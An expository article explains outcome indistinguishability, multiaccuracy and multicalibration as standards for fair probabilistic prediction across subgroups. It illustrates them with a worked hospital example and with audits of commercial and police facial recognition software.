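# Outcome indistinguishability and fairness to subgroups in prediction

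## How can a predictor be accurate on average and still fail a minority?

Outcome indistinguishability is a standard for programs that assign probabilities to people, such as the chance that a patient survives for five years or that a borrower repays a loan. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) introduced it, taking the central idea from cryptography and complexity theory. Roughly, a program meets the standard if no test in a stated collection can distinguish people's real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the program's probabilities. The standard matters for fairness because the collection can include a test for each group of people. The more usual measures assess everyone together, so a program can do very well on them while being badly wrong about a small group.

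### Scores, losses and calibration

A predictor is a function p that gives each individual a score between 0 and 1, read as the probability of a yes outcome. The program computes this score from a record of the person, such as their age, test results and earlier admissions. Dwork and colleagues call the unknown process that produces real individuals and their outcomes Nature, and write p* for the true probability that Nature assigns to each individual. Nobody observes p*, because a patient either recovers or does not, and no one can tell from that single outcome whether the chance of recovery was 0.6 or 0.9, or whether the outcome was determined from the start.

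In this literature, a group is a set of people whom some rule can pick out from their records. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, represent each group as a function that takes a person's data and returns 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The rule need not mention race or sex, so "over 60, with two earlier admissions" defines a group just as "women" does. People who share only an unrecorded trait do not form a group in this sense.

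Because p* cannot be observed, developers judge a predictor against outcomes. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction once the outcome is known. The most common example is the squared loss, (y − v)², where v is the score and y is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 if the patient recovers and 0.81 if the patient does not. The average error is the mean loss over everyone, and training a predictor usually means searching a family of functions for the one with the lowest average. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain that this is sensible because the expected squared loss is the average squared distance between p and p*, plus a remainder that depends only on p*. A lower loss therefore means scores closer to p*. But the distance is averaged over the whole population, and nobody can tell from the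 records how much of a given loss is distance and how much is remainder.

Calibration requires that, among people given score v, a fraction v have the outcome. For example, it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain. This gives a score a meaning that low average error does not, but calibration is a weak requirement on its own. Gopalan and Hu point out that a predictor that gives every person the overall average is perfectly calibrated. They also describe a disease predictor that is well calibrated over all patients but poorly calibrated for those with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure much.

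### A hospital with 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of 1,000 patients will recover without treatment. Of the 900 patients in the majority, 95% will recover. Of the 100 in a smaller group G, which the hospital could identify from its records, only 45% will. A program gives every patient a score of 0.9, and the hospital sends home anyone who scores 0.5 or more, so it sends everyone home.

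| | Majority (900) | Group G (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover without treatment | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Right decisions, everyone scored 0.9 | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| Average squared error, everyone scored 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Average squared error, each group scored at its own rate | 0.0475 | 0.2475 | 0.0675 |

The program is right for 90% of patients. It is also perfectly calibrated on the whole population, since it gives everyone a score of 0.9 and 900 of the 1,000 patients recover. But the hospital sends home 55 members of G who needed treatment.

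The average squared error barely reflects the predictor's failure on G because G has a weight of only 0.1. The average is 0.9 × 0.05 for the majority plus 0.1 × 0.45 for G, or 0.09. A second predictor that gives each group its own recovery rate, 0.95 for the majority and 0.45 for G, lowers it to 0.0675. The share of right decisions changes even less. With a score of 0.45, everyone in G would stay for treatment, so the number of right decisions in G would rise from 45 to 55 and overall accuracy from 90% to 91%.

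The difference of 0.0225 follows from a simple formula. If a group makes up a share s of the population and its rate differs from everyone else's by d, then predicting the overall average for everyone gives a mean squared error s(1 − s)d² higher than predicting each side's own rate. Here that is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.25. If G had 10 members in 1,000 and the same gap of 50 points, the difference would fall to about 0.0025, although the predictions would be no better for G's members.

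Training minimises only the total loss. Suppose a program must give everybody the same score, and the best score would be 0.95 for majority patients and 0.45 for members of G. With nine majority patients for each member of G, the program settles on 0.9. A more flexible program could learn to score G separately, but developers commonly add a penalty for complicated models, and the reduction in loss may not outweigh it. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) shows mathematically that, more generally, when the minority is small and varies little, the predictor that minimises the total loss is close to the one trained on the majority alone.

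*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes the same mechanism in the automated scoring of school work. High-scoring answers by pupils still learning English make up less than 1% of the responses in its data, so other pupils' answers largely determine the program's threshold for a high score. In an example by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a lender also has a commercial motive. If few people in a community repay their loans, an algorithm that maximises returns may fit the rest of the market closely and give everyone in that community the same low score, including those who would have repaid. These failures can occur even when the outcome records are unbiased, and biased records are a further problem.

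One family of remedies changes how much weight each group gets during training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a method that gives more weight to groups with high loss, in order to minimise the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. The method needs a list of groups, so someone must have identified G beforehand.

### Two audits of face software

The best-known documented case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as female or male. The programs give labels rather than probabilities, but an average hides a group's errors in the same way. The test set consisted of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries chosen for a fair balance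 of women and men and of light and dark skin. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the analysis counted the top three points as darker.

The overall error rate was 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM. For darker-skinned women it was 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% respectively, and for lighter-skinned men it was at most 0.8%. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but 61% to 72% of each system's errors.

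Even the overall figures look this bad only because the test set was balanced. In IJB-A, a United States government benchmark of the time, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's program had kept its error rate for each of the four groups on that mix of faces, its overall error rate would have been about 2.2%.

Poorer photographs from some African parliaments might have explained part of the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the pictures were consistent and the range of skin types was wide. In that group, Microsoft's product misclassified only darker-skinned women. The audit tested products from 2017 and, like them, sorted people into two classes by perceived gender.

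A more recent audit covers software with more serious uses. British police compare faces from CCTV or phone footage with custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the audit. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested the search software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, with photographs of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 images, balanced by sex and by three ethnic groups. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the candidates that score above a threshold.

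In 3,914 of the searches the person was absent from the reference set, so any candidate was a false one. At a threshold of 0.8 the software found the right person in 99.0% of the searches where there was someone to find, and returned a false candidate in 2.7% of those where there was not. That second figure breaks down very unevenly:

| False candidate returned, threshold 0.8 | Women | Men | Both |
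|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| All | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The figure for Black women is based on 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so it is uncertain. But the gap between Black women and Black men is far too large to be due to chance. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false candidate, but searches then found the right person only 91.9% of the time overall and 86.9% of the time for Black subjects.

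The person at risk of a false match is someone in the reference set who resembles the person in the photograph, usually of the same sex and ethnicity. How often false matches happen in practice also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory reweighted its searches to match arrest figures, in which Black women account for about 1% of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates.

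Officers must check each match by eye and look for corroboration, and the Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its software had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The officers' checks seem less reliable than the rules suggest. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that the algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing The Guardian.

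### Groups that overlap

An auditor who had checked the police software by ethnicity alone would have reported 5.5% for Black subjects, a figure that is accurate for neither the women nor the men. Checking one attribute at a time can miss even more. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population in which Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman, and rejects every Black woman and every white man. Because it accepts half of each sex and half of each race, it passes any check that compares acceptance rates by sex or by race. They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party.

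The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found violations of the same kind when they trained standard models on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that the pattern was widespread in follow-up experiments in 2019, including in models that developers had corrected with common fairness methods.

Some concern about intersections is overstated, though. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) audited 13 open language models with 10,000 synthetic Indian personas. They argue that many audits flag a subgroup merely because it fares worse than any one of its attributes alone would suggest, which is bound to happen when two separate disadvantages add up. Once they allowed for this, single attributes could explain much of the reported intersectional bias, leaving a small core of real interactions. The police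 figures look like a real interaction. If the effects of sex and ethnicity only added up, the gap between women and men would be about the same in each ethnic group, but it is 9.5 points among Black subjects, 0.1 among White subjects and reversed among Asian subjects. The distinction matters to whoever has to repair the software, although it makes no difference to someone wrongly returned as a candidate.

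An auditor could check every combination of protected attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With d attributes there are 2^d groups, so the 18 attributes in a crime data set that Kearns and colleagues used give 262,144. The amount of data needed to estimate a rate for every group grows only in proportion to d, and the main difficulty is the computation needed to search through the groups. An auditor also cannot require good treatment for every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier fails the set of people it got wrong, and that set can be identified only in hindsight.

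Hébert-Johnson and colleagues fix a family of rules in advance, such as all combinations of four recorded attributes or all small decision trees, and require accurate predictions for every sufficiently large group that a rule in the family can pick out. The groups may overlap. In the lending example, the lender could pass a check on the community as a whole by giving every member the community's average repayment rate. Under the stronger requirement, if some rule in the family picks out the members likely to repay, their scores must be accurate too.

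## What does outcome indistinguishability demand?

Suppose a program gives a cancer patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years. Nobody can repeat those years and count how often the patient survives, but the number can be read as a frequency among similar patients. If the record holds only the patient's age and the shape of the tumour, many patients share it, and the prediction can mean that 70% of them survive. Dwork and colleagues point out that this reading fails for the detailed records that programs now use. Once a record includes a genome or a borrower's browsing history, no two people have the same one, so each person is the only member of their type.

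Nobody can observe p*, the patient's true probability of the outcome, so we can't check the score against it. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid argued that a forecaster's 30% chance of rain is rarely an estimate of some objective probability, and that we can judge forecasts against the weather without asking what the "true" probability was. Outcome indistinguishability likewise leaves open what p* is, and requires only that the scores be consistent with what an observer could find out.

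### Indistinguishability in cryptography

The precise meaning of "could find out" comes from cryptography. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, presents the idea as a game. An adversary sees an encryption of one of two known messages and must determine which message it is. Random guessing succeeds half the time. The encryption is secure if no adversary does noticeably better and the best success rate approaches one half very quickly as the key gets longer.

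This standard covers only adversaries with limited computing power. If a message encrypted with a public key can be decrypted in only one way, then no ciphertext can encrypt both "yes" and "no", so an adversary with unlimited time could always tell the two apart by trying every key. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) gives the standard definitions. The statistical distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each possible value. For the encryptions of "yes" and "no", it is 1, the maximum. A distinguisher is an algorithm that receives a value from one of the distributions and answers 1 or 0, and its advantage is the difference between its rates of answering 1 on the two. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage, however large the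 statistical distance is.

### The definition

Dwork and colleagues apply this idea to prediction by treating a predictor as a simulator. For a patient with a score of 0.7, the simulator records "survives" with probability 0.7. Doing this for every patient produces files that look like a hospital's own, with real patients and simulated outcomes. A distinguisher tries to tell the two sets of files apart.

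Formally, Nature is a distribution over pairs (i, o*), where i is an individual, represented by a record, and o* is the real outcome, 1 or 0. A predictor p defines a second distribution over pairs (i, õ). It draws the individual i exactly as Nature does, and then sets õ to 1 with probability p_i, the score of i. Fix a class 𝒜 of distinguishers and a tolerance ε greater than 0. The predictor p is (𝒜, ε)-outcome-indistinguishable if, for every distinguisher A in 𝒜, the difference

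Pr[A(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]

lies between −ε and ε. Each probability is taken over the random choice of the individual, the outcome and any coins that A itself tosses. In this basic version A sees only a record and an outcome, while stronger versions also let it see the score, query the predictor or read its code.

In the hospital example, take the distinguisher that outputs 1 if the patient belongs to G and recovers. On real outcomes it outputs 1 for 45 patients in 1,000, a rate of 0.045. On outcomes simulated from a score of 0.9 for everyone, its rate is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Its advantage is the difference, 0.045, so the predictor fails at any tolerance below that. A distinguisher that ignores the record and repeats the outcome outputs 1 for 90% of patients in both cases, so it has no advantage.

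What outcome indistinguishability demands therefore depends on the class of distinguishers, which someone has to choose. An auditor can also use data to find a distinguisher. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) describes a statistical test that in effect checks a classifier against a distinguisher trained on data held back for the purpose.

In his comments on the paper by Dwork and colleagues, the complexity theorist Oded Goldreich considers the form of the definition apart from its motivation. He describes two joint distributions, (X, Y) and (X, Y′), that agree on their first element. Read this way, the basic version is a special case of ordinary computational indistinguishability. The stronger versions go beyond it because they give the distinguisher extra information about one of the two distributions, such as the probability used to draw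 the simulated outcome.

### Passing without being close to the truth

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the definition with a population in which half the people have a true probability of 1 and the other half 0. If the halves are easy to identify, a developer can learn a close approximation of p*. But if no efficient algorithm can guess a person's half from their record noticeably more than 50% of the time, then a predictor that gives everyone a score of 1/2 is indistinguishable from Nature to every efficient observer.

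A short calculation shows why. For any predictor, the difference between A's two rates equals the average over individuals of

(p*_i − p_i) × (A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)).

The second factor shows how A's answer for that person changes with the outcome. In the illustration, the first factor is +1/2 for people in one half and −1/2 for people in the other, so A can have an advantage only if the second factor tends to be higher in one half than in the other. In that case, an algorithm can use the second factor to guess which half a person is in. It guesses "certain yes" where the factor is 1 and "certain no" where it is −1, and tosses a coin where it is 0. If A had an advantage of 0.1, this algorithm would guess correctly 60% of the time, but by assumption no such algorithm exists.

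Every score in this example is wrong by 0.5, so an outcome-indistinguishable predictor can be far from p*. This can also happen in the hospital. Suppose the predictor gives each patient their group's recovery rate, 0.95 or 0.45, and no distinguisher in the class can detect anything else in the records that bears on recovery. If all patients in a group really have the same chance of recovery, the scores equal p* exactly. If each recovery was determined in advance, the scores differ from p* by 0.135 on average. In both cases the predictor is outcome indistinguishable and its average squared error against the outcomes is 0.0675, so we can't tell from either result which case is true.

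How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives the optimistic view that if no computational process can tell a model's data from Nature's, the model effectively is the process that generates the data. That is reasonable to tell a hospital planning its beds, but harder to tell a patient whose true probability is 0 and who has been given a score of 1/2. Dwork and colleagues' constructions show that developers can learn models that withstand very powerful scrutiny, but also that they can learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection will detect. They contrast this with pseudorandomness, where the output of a simple deterministic procedure passes for random, because here a simple random procedure passes for laws that may be deterministic and very complicated.

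The predictor p can be far from p* only because the class of distinguishers is limited. Suppose the class contained, for every possible set of people, a distinguisher that answers 1 when the person is in the set and the outcome is yes. One of these sets consists of everyone whose score is too low, and another of everyone whose score is too high. If p passes the distinguishers for these two sets at tolerance ε, the average distance between p and p* is at most 2ε. But 1,000 patients form 2^1000 sets, and for most of them, no rule that picks out the members is much shorter than a list of those members.

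Outcome indistinguishability is also limited by the information in the records. A genome identifies almost everyone uniquely, but it does not determine whether they will repay a loan. If the hospital later adds a blood test that separates patients who will recover from those who will not, a predictor that passed before may fail, because the distinguishers can now use the result. Dwork and colleagues propose continuing to train the old predictor on the fuller records. They show that these updates cannot continue indefinitely, because each time new data gives the distinguishers a significant new advantage, the predictor can be updated to bring its scores significantly closer to p*.

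### Why not compare the probabilities themselves?

Dwork and colleagues consider a stronger definition, called prediction indistinguishability, that might seem to close the gap. The distinguisher sees a real outcome o* with either the true probability, as (i, o*, p*_i), or the predictor's score, as (i, o*, p_i), and must not be able to tell which.

A very simple distinguisher shows how much this demands. Given an outcome o and a number p, it outputs 0 with probability |o − p| and 1 otherwise, so it outputs 1 more often when p is close to o. In the population of hidden halves, the true probability always equals the outcome, so given the true probability, the distinguisher outputs 1 every time. Given a score of 1/2, it outputs 1 only half the time. Its advantage is 0.5, which is the distance between the scores and p*. The advantage equals this distance whenever every true probability is 0 or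 1, so the hospital's two-rate predictor would fail with an advantage of 0.135 if recoveries were determined in advance.

Dwork and colleagues prove a slightly more general statement. If p* is within τ, on average, of a function that takes only the values 0 and 1, then any predictor that passes this one distinguisher at tolerance ε is within 4τ + ε of p*. The bound is informative only when Nature is close to deterministic. If everyone's true probability were 1/2, the distinguisher would output 1 half the time whatever the scores were, so passing it would not show that the predictor was close to p*.

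The nearly deterministic case alone makes the definition unworkable as a general standard, though. If Nature had settled each outcome in advance by a fair coin, a developer could get close to p* only by observing nearly everyone's outcome. If Nature used a pseudorandom function, which no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one, every efficient predictor would fail. Nobody could run the check anyway, because it takes p* as an input. Outcome indistinguishability avoids the problem by comparing real outcomes with outcomes drawn from the predictor's probabilities, which doesn't require p*.

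### Forecasting tests and distinguishers

Statisticians and economists had studied how to check probabilities long before 2020, mostly using weather forecasts as their example. Dawid considered a forecaster who announces each day the probability of rain on the next. Someone chooses which days to check, deciding whether to include each day before knowing its weather. Dawid proved that if the forecaster's probabilities are coherent (roughly, they obey the laws of probability), the forecaster must be certain that, over any infinite set of days chosen this way, the gap between the share of rainy days and the average forecast will shrink to zero.

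Checking the days with a forecast near 30% tests ordinary calibration, but checking other sets of days can reveal more. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster treats successive events as independent and ends up announcing their long-run rate. These forecasts are calibrated overall, but if one yes makes another more likely, checking only the occasions that follow a yes will expose the mistake. The set of days has the same role here as group G has in the hospital.

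Dawid's theorem is about forecasters' confidence in themselves. Economists later asked what an outsider learns when a forecaster passes a test, and found that someone who knows nothing about the process behind the data can pass too. Pomatto (2021) recounts how Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a randomised procedure can pass the calibration test however the data turn out. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended this result to every test that does not reject a forecaster who announces the true probabilities.

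Sandroni's result places no limit on the forecaster's computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, constructed a fast test and a distribution for Nature such that an ignorant forecaster can fool the test only by solving computationally difficult problems. Dwork and colleagues later placed the computational limits on the class of distinguishers instead.

They also separate "test" from "distinguisher", which the pseudorandomness literature tends to use interchangeably. In the forecasting literature, a test is something to pass, and a higher chance of passing is better. A distinguisher should output 1 as often on simulated outcomes as on real ones, so outputting 1 more often can be a failure. A forecasting test must also be one that a truthful forecaster passes with high probability under every possible Nature, since otherwise failing it would not show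 that the forecasts were bad. Distinguishers have no such restriction because they compare the predictor with the actual Nature.

An example from Dwork and colleagues applies to the hospital. A distinguisher uses data on many patients to estimate the recovery rate in each of two groups. It outputs 0 with probability equal to the gap between the rates, and otherwise outputs 1. On real outcomes, the gap between the majority and G is 0.5, so it outputs 1 half the time. On outcomes simulated from a score of 0.9 for everyone, there is essentially no gap, so it outputs 1 nearly always. The uniform score therefore does far better than reality if the procedure is used as a test of equal outcomes, but the distinguisher's advantage of about 0.5 shows that the predictor is wrong.

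Outcome and prediction indistinguishability are nearly equivalent for tests that every Nature passes, meaning tests that almost always accept outcomes drawn from the probabilities shown to them. Such a test almost always accepts real outcomes shown with p* and simulated outcomes shown with the predictor's scores, so both definitions come down to whether it also accepts real outcomes shown with the predictor's scores. Dwork and colleagues prove that a predictor that meets either definition at tolerance ε meets the other at 3ε. Calibration tests are of this kind, which is why they can work without access to p*.

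### Sources in complexity theory and fairness

The central theorem was available by 2009, in work unrelated to forecasts or fairness. In *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan took an arbitrary function g with values between 0 and 1 and a family of functions called distinguishers. They proved that a simulator h can always be built from a limited number of functions in the family so that the averages of g × f and h × f differ by at most ε for every f in the family. The number of functions needed depends on ε and not on how complicated g is. They stress that h may be wrong on many inputs. Roughly, the theorem guarantees that the distinguishers cannot separate the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low.

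Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, showed that the 2009 condition is identical to multiaccuracy, a requirement from the later work on fairness that average scores match average outcomes in every group of a collection. The condition is also essentially the basic version of outcome indistinguishability, with g in place of p* and h in place of the predictor. They then used the stronger requirement of multicalibration to improve several classical theorems of complexity theory.

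In the 2009 theorem the simulator is larger than the distinguishers it fools, and several arguments suggested that it had to be. Dwork and Tankala (2025) show in *Supersimulators* that it can be smaller. For every target function there is some size s at which a simulator of size at most s fools all distinguishers of size up to s^100, leaving each an advantage of at most 1/10. The size s depends on the target, and for records of n bits the theorem guarantees only that s is below n^(10^300), so it proves that such a simulator exists but does not give a practical way to build one. The construction was already implicit in the original paper on outcome indistinguishability. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), by the same pair, uses supersimulators to characterise which properties of an unknown function a small circuit can check from a few labelled examples.

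The concern with groups comes from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within every group that a rule from a family fixed in advance can pick out. If an auditor looks at the outcomes and then finds a set of people who did better than their scores predicted, the auditor cannot tell whether the program overlooked their potential or they were lucky. Fixing the rules beforehand gives a way to decide. The true probabilities p* would satisfy the requirement for any collection of groups, but they are usually too complicated to learn. Dwork and colleagues later showed that multicalibration is equivalent to outcome indistinguishability for a closely related class of distinguishers that also see the score.

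More recently, Gopalan and Hu have described ordinary calibration in the same terms. They compare the pair (score, real outcome) with the pair (score, simulated outcome), leaving out the record. The scores have the same distribution in both pairs, and the simulated outcome is yes with probability v for people with score v. The two distributions are therefore identical exactly when, for every score v, a fraction v of the people with that score really have the outcome, which is the definition of perfect calibration. For predictors that are only roughly calibrated, one can measure the error as the largest advantage that a limited family of distinguishers achieves, or as a distance between the two distributions. Gopalan and Hu think it plausible that this view of calibration is older than the paper by Dwork and colleagues, though they found no reference for it.

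The hospital's uniform score of 0.9 passes this comparison because a distinguisher that receives only scores and outcomes has no data on which patients belong to G.

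## How does a distinguisher check the treatment of a group?

The distinguisher that exposed the hospital's uniform score is a group test, which Dwork and colleagues define for any group S. The test for S answers 1 when the person is in S and the outcome is yes, and 0 otherwise, so its rate of answering 1 is the share of the whole population who are in S and have a yes outcome. For G, where a yes outcome means recovery, the rate was 0.045 on real outcomes and 0.09 on simulated ones.

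Each rate is a product of two numbers. On real outcomes it is the group's share of the population times the fraction of its members with a yes outcome. On simulated outcomes it is the same share times the members' average score. The size of the advantage is therefore

share of S × |real yes rate in S − average score in S|,

which for G is 0.1 × 0.45, or 0.045. An auditor can find this figure without simulating anything, because the scores of G's members add up to the number of recoveries that the predictor implies. Here they add up to 90, and 45 patients recovered. If the scores were right, chance would typically move the number of recoveries by about 3 in either direction, so bad luck cannot explain a shortfall of 45.

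The formula contains only figures for S, so the test compares a group's predicted rate with its real rate and never compares one group with another. A predictor that gives the majority 0.95 and G 0.45 has an advantage of 0 on both group tests, although the scores differ by 50 percentage points. A predictor that gave both groups the same average score would fail at least one of the tests at a small enough tolerance, because the real rates differ.

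Dwork and colleagues call this approach evidence-based fairness. It relies on tests that Nature always passes, because the true probabilities p* average to the real rate in every group. A developer therefore never has to move the scores away from the truth to satisfy the tests. Nature can fail a parity notion, which requires equal rates across groups. However, the evidence consists of recorded outcomes, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues aim to prevent only the bias that the analysis adds, not the bias already in the training data.

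### Multiaccuracy and the size of the group

A predictor is multiaccurate for a collection of groups, with error α, if its average score in each group is within α of that group's real yes rate. For the uniform score of 0.9, the gap is 0.45 in G and 0.05 in the majority.

The group test multiplies the gap by the group's share of the population, so a tolerance that looks strict can be very loose for a small group. At a tolerance of 0.05, a group with 10% of the population can have a gap of up to 0.5, so the hospital's uniform score passes. For a group with 1% of the population, a tolerance of 0.01 allows any gap, since no gap can be larger than 1.

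Dwork and colleagues prove that multiaccuracy follows from outcome indistinguishability if the tolerance is scaled to the size of the smallest group. Let γ be the share of the smallest group in the collection, and suppose every group test has an advantage of at most α × γ. The gap in a group is the test's advantage divided by the group's share. That share is at least γ, so the gap is at most αγ/γ, which is α. To limit the error to 0.1 in the hospital, the tolerance must be 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and the test's advantage against the uniform score is 4.5 times that. The same tolerance applies to the majority, so its average score can be off by only 0.011, a much stricter limit than the intended 0.1.

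Papers differ on whether to include the group's share in the error. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) defines the multiaccuracy error as the largest absolute value of the average of c(x) × (y − p(x)), where x is the person's record, y is the outcome and c is any function in a chosen class. If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the absolute value of this average is the group test's advantage. By this definition the uniform score is multiaccurate at a tolerance of 0.05, but by the definition in Dwork and colleagues' paper its error is 0.45.

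| Everyone scored 0.9 | Majority (900) | Group G (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Real recovery rate | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Gap between rate and score | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Gap × share (group test's advantage) | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Gap × square root of share | 0.047 | 0.142 |

The two groups have the same advantage because the score is right on average over all patients, so it predicts 45 recoveries too many in G and 45 too few in the majority. An auditor who looked only at advantages would rank the two errors equal, although the scores in G are nine times further from the group's real rate than the majority's scores are from theirs. For this reason, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports both the unscaled error and the worst group's error divided by its share.

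Dividing by the share has a drawback, because estimates for small groups are noisy. In experiments at Meta, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025, *Measuring multi-calibration*) found that a measure that didn't account for this was mostly noise. They multiply each group's error by a factor roughly proportional to the square root of the group's size, because the chance error in an estimated rate shrinks by about that factor as the group grows, and report the largest result. The last row of the table approximates this for the hospital, and G now stands out. A group of 10 patients with the same gap of 0.45 would get only 0.045, slightly below the majority's value. That makes sense for deciding where the evidence of an error is strongest, but the ten patients' scores would still be 45 points too high.

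### From any distinguisher back to groups

A class may contain distinguishers that are not group tests, and Dwork and colleagues show that multiaccuracy can control these too. Take any distinguisher A that tosses no coins. Let S₁ be the people for whom A answers 1 if the outcome is yes, and S₀ the people for whom it answers 1 if the outcome is no. Then A answers 1 exactly when a person in S₁ has a yes outcome or a person in S₀ has a no outcome. Its advantage is therefore at most

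share of S₁ × gap in S₁ + share of S₀ × gap in S₀.

The gap in S₀ is the same whether one counts yes outcomes or no outcomes, because the two rates add up to 1. Neither group's share can exceed 1, so if both gaps are at most ε/2, the advantage is at most ε. A developer who wants outcome indistinguishability at tolerance ε can therefore replace each distinguisher with two groups and aim for multiaccuracy with error ε/2. Going from multiaccuracy to outcome indistinguishability needs no correction for group size, because a small group adds little to the advantage.

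In the hospital example, suppose a distinguisher answers 1 for members of G who recover and for majority patients who do not, so S₁ is G and S₀ is the majority. On real outcomes it answers 1 for 45 + 45 patients, a rate of 0.09. On outcomes simulated from the uniform score it answers 1 for about 90 + 90, a rate of 0.18. Its advantage is therefore 0.09, the sum of the advantages of the two group tests. With a tolerance of 0.05, the uniform score passes both group tests but fails this one.

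In *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*, Rothblum explains that "equivalent" is meant loosely here, in the sense that each notion can enforce the other for closely related classes. The classes are close enough for the result to be useful. Deciding whether someone belongs to S₁ or S₀ takes one run of A, and running a group test takes little more than checking membership, so a class of efficient distinguishers corresponds to a collection of groups that an efficient program can identify. Translating a group S into its group test and back also recovers S, since S₁ is S itself and S₀ is empty.

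### When the average is right and the scores are wrong

Suppose that 70% of patients in one half of G recover without treatment and 20% in the other half do, so the rate for G as a whole is still 0.45. Now suppose a predictor separates the halves correctly but swaps their scores, giving 0.2 to the patients with a 70% chance of recovery and 0.7 to those with a 20% chance. Its average score in G is also 0.45, so the group test has an advantage of 0.

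With its cut-off of 0.5, the hospital discharges the 50 members of G who are more likely to need treatment, and only 10 of them recover. It keeps the other 50, of whom 35 would have recovered at home.

| Scores in G | Advantage of the group test | Largest advantage of a test for group and score | Right decisions in G, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for everyone | 0.045 | 0.045 | 45 |
| 0.45 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 55 |
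| 0.7 and 0.2, swapped | 0 | 0.025 | 25 |
| 0.7 and 0.2, correct | 0 | 0 | 75 |

By number of right decisions, the swapped scores are worse for G than the uniform 0.9 that the group test was meant to catch.

A distinguisher can detect the swap if it also receives the score. For example, it can answer 1 when the patient is in G, the outcome is yes and the score is 0.7. Of the 50 patients in G with that score, 10 actually recover, so the distinguisher answers 1 at a rate of 0.01. When the simulator draws their outcomes from the score, 35 recover on average, and the rate is 0.035. The difference of 0.025 is the distinguisher's advantage. Dwork and colleagues call the definition sample-access outcome indistinguishability when distinguishers receive the score, and no-access outcome indistinguishability in its basic version.

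Group tests could also detect the swap if the collection contained each half of G as a separate group. But the rule that separates the halves may be more complicated than any rule in the collection. The predictor's scores already separate the halves, so a test that receives the scores doesn't need such a rule.

In an example from Dwork and colleagues, everyone has a true probability of 1/2, and a predictor gives each person a score of 0 or 1 at random. In any reasonably large group that a simple rule can pick out, about half the members have a score of 1, so the average is right and the predictor is multiaccurate. Yet it gives opposite scores to people with identical prospects. A test that outputs 1 only when the score is 1 and the outcome is yes does so 25% of the time on real outcomes and 50% of the time on simulated ones.

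If only members of G have a score of 0.7, a calibration check over all patients also detects the swap, because only 20% of those members recover. But other patients with the same score can hide the error. Suppose the predictor also gives 0.7 to 100 majority patients, 95 of whom recover. Then 105 of the 150 patients with that score recover, which is exactly 70%, so the score looks calibrated. The test for members of G with a score of 0.7 still has an advantage of 0.025.

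### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires that, for each group S in the collection and each score v, the real yes rate among members of S with score v is within α of v. The swapped predictor is off by 0.5 at both of its scores in G.

The requirement can also be stated as multiaccuracy for smaller groups, each containing the members of one group who share a score. These smaller groups depend on the predictor, so they change whenever a developer changes the scores, and a method for building such predictors has to account for this.

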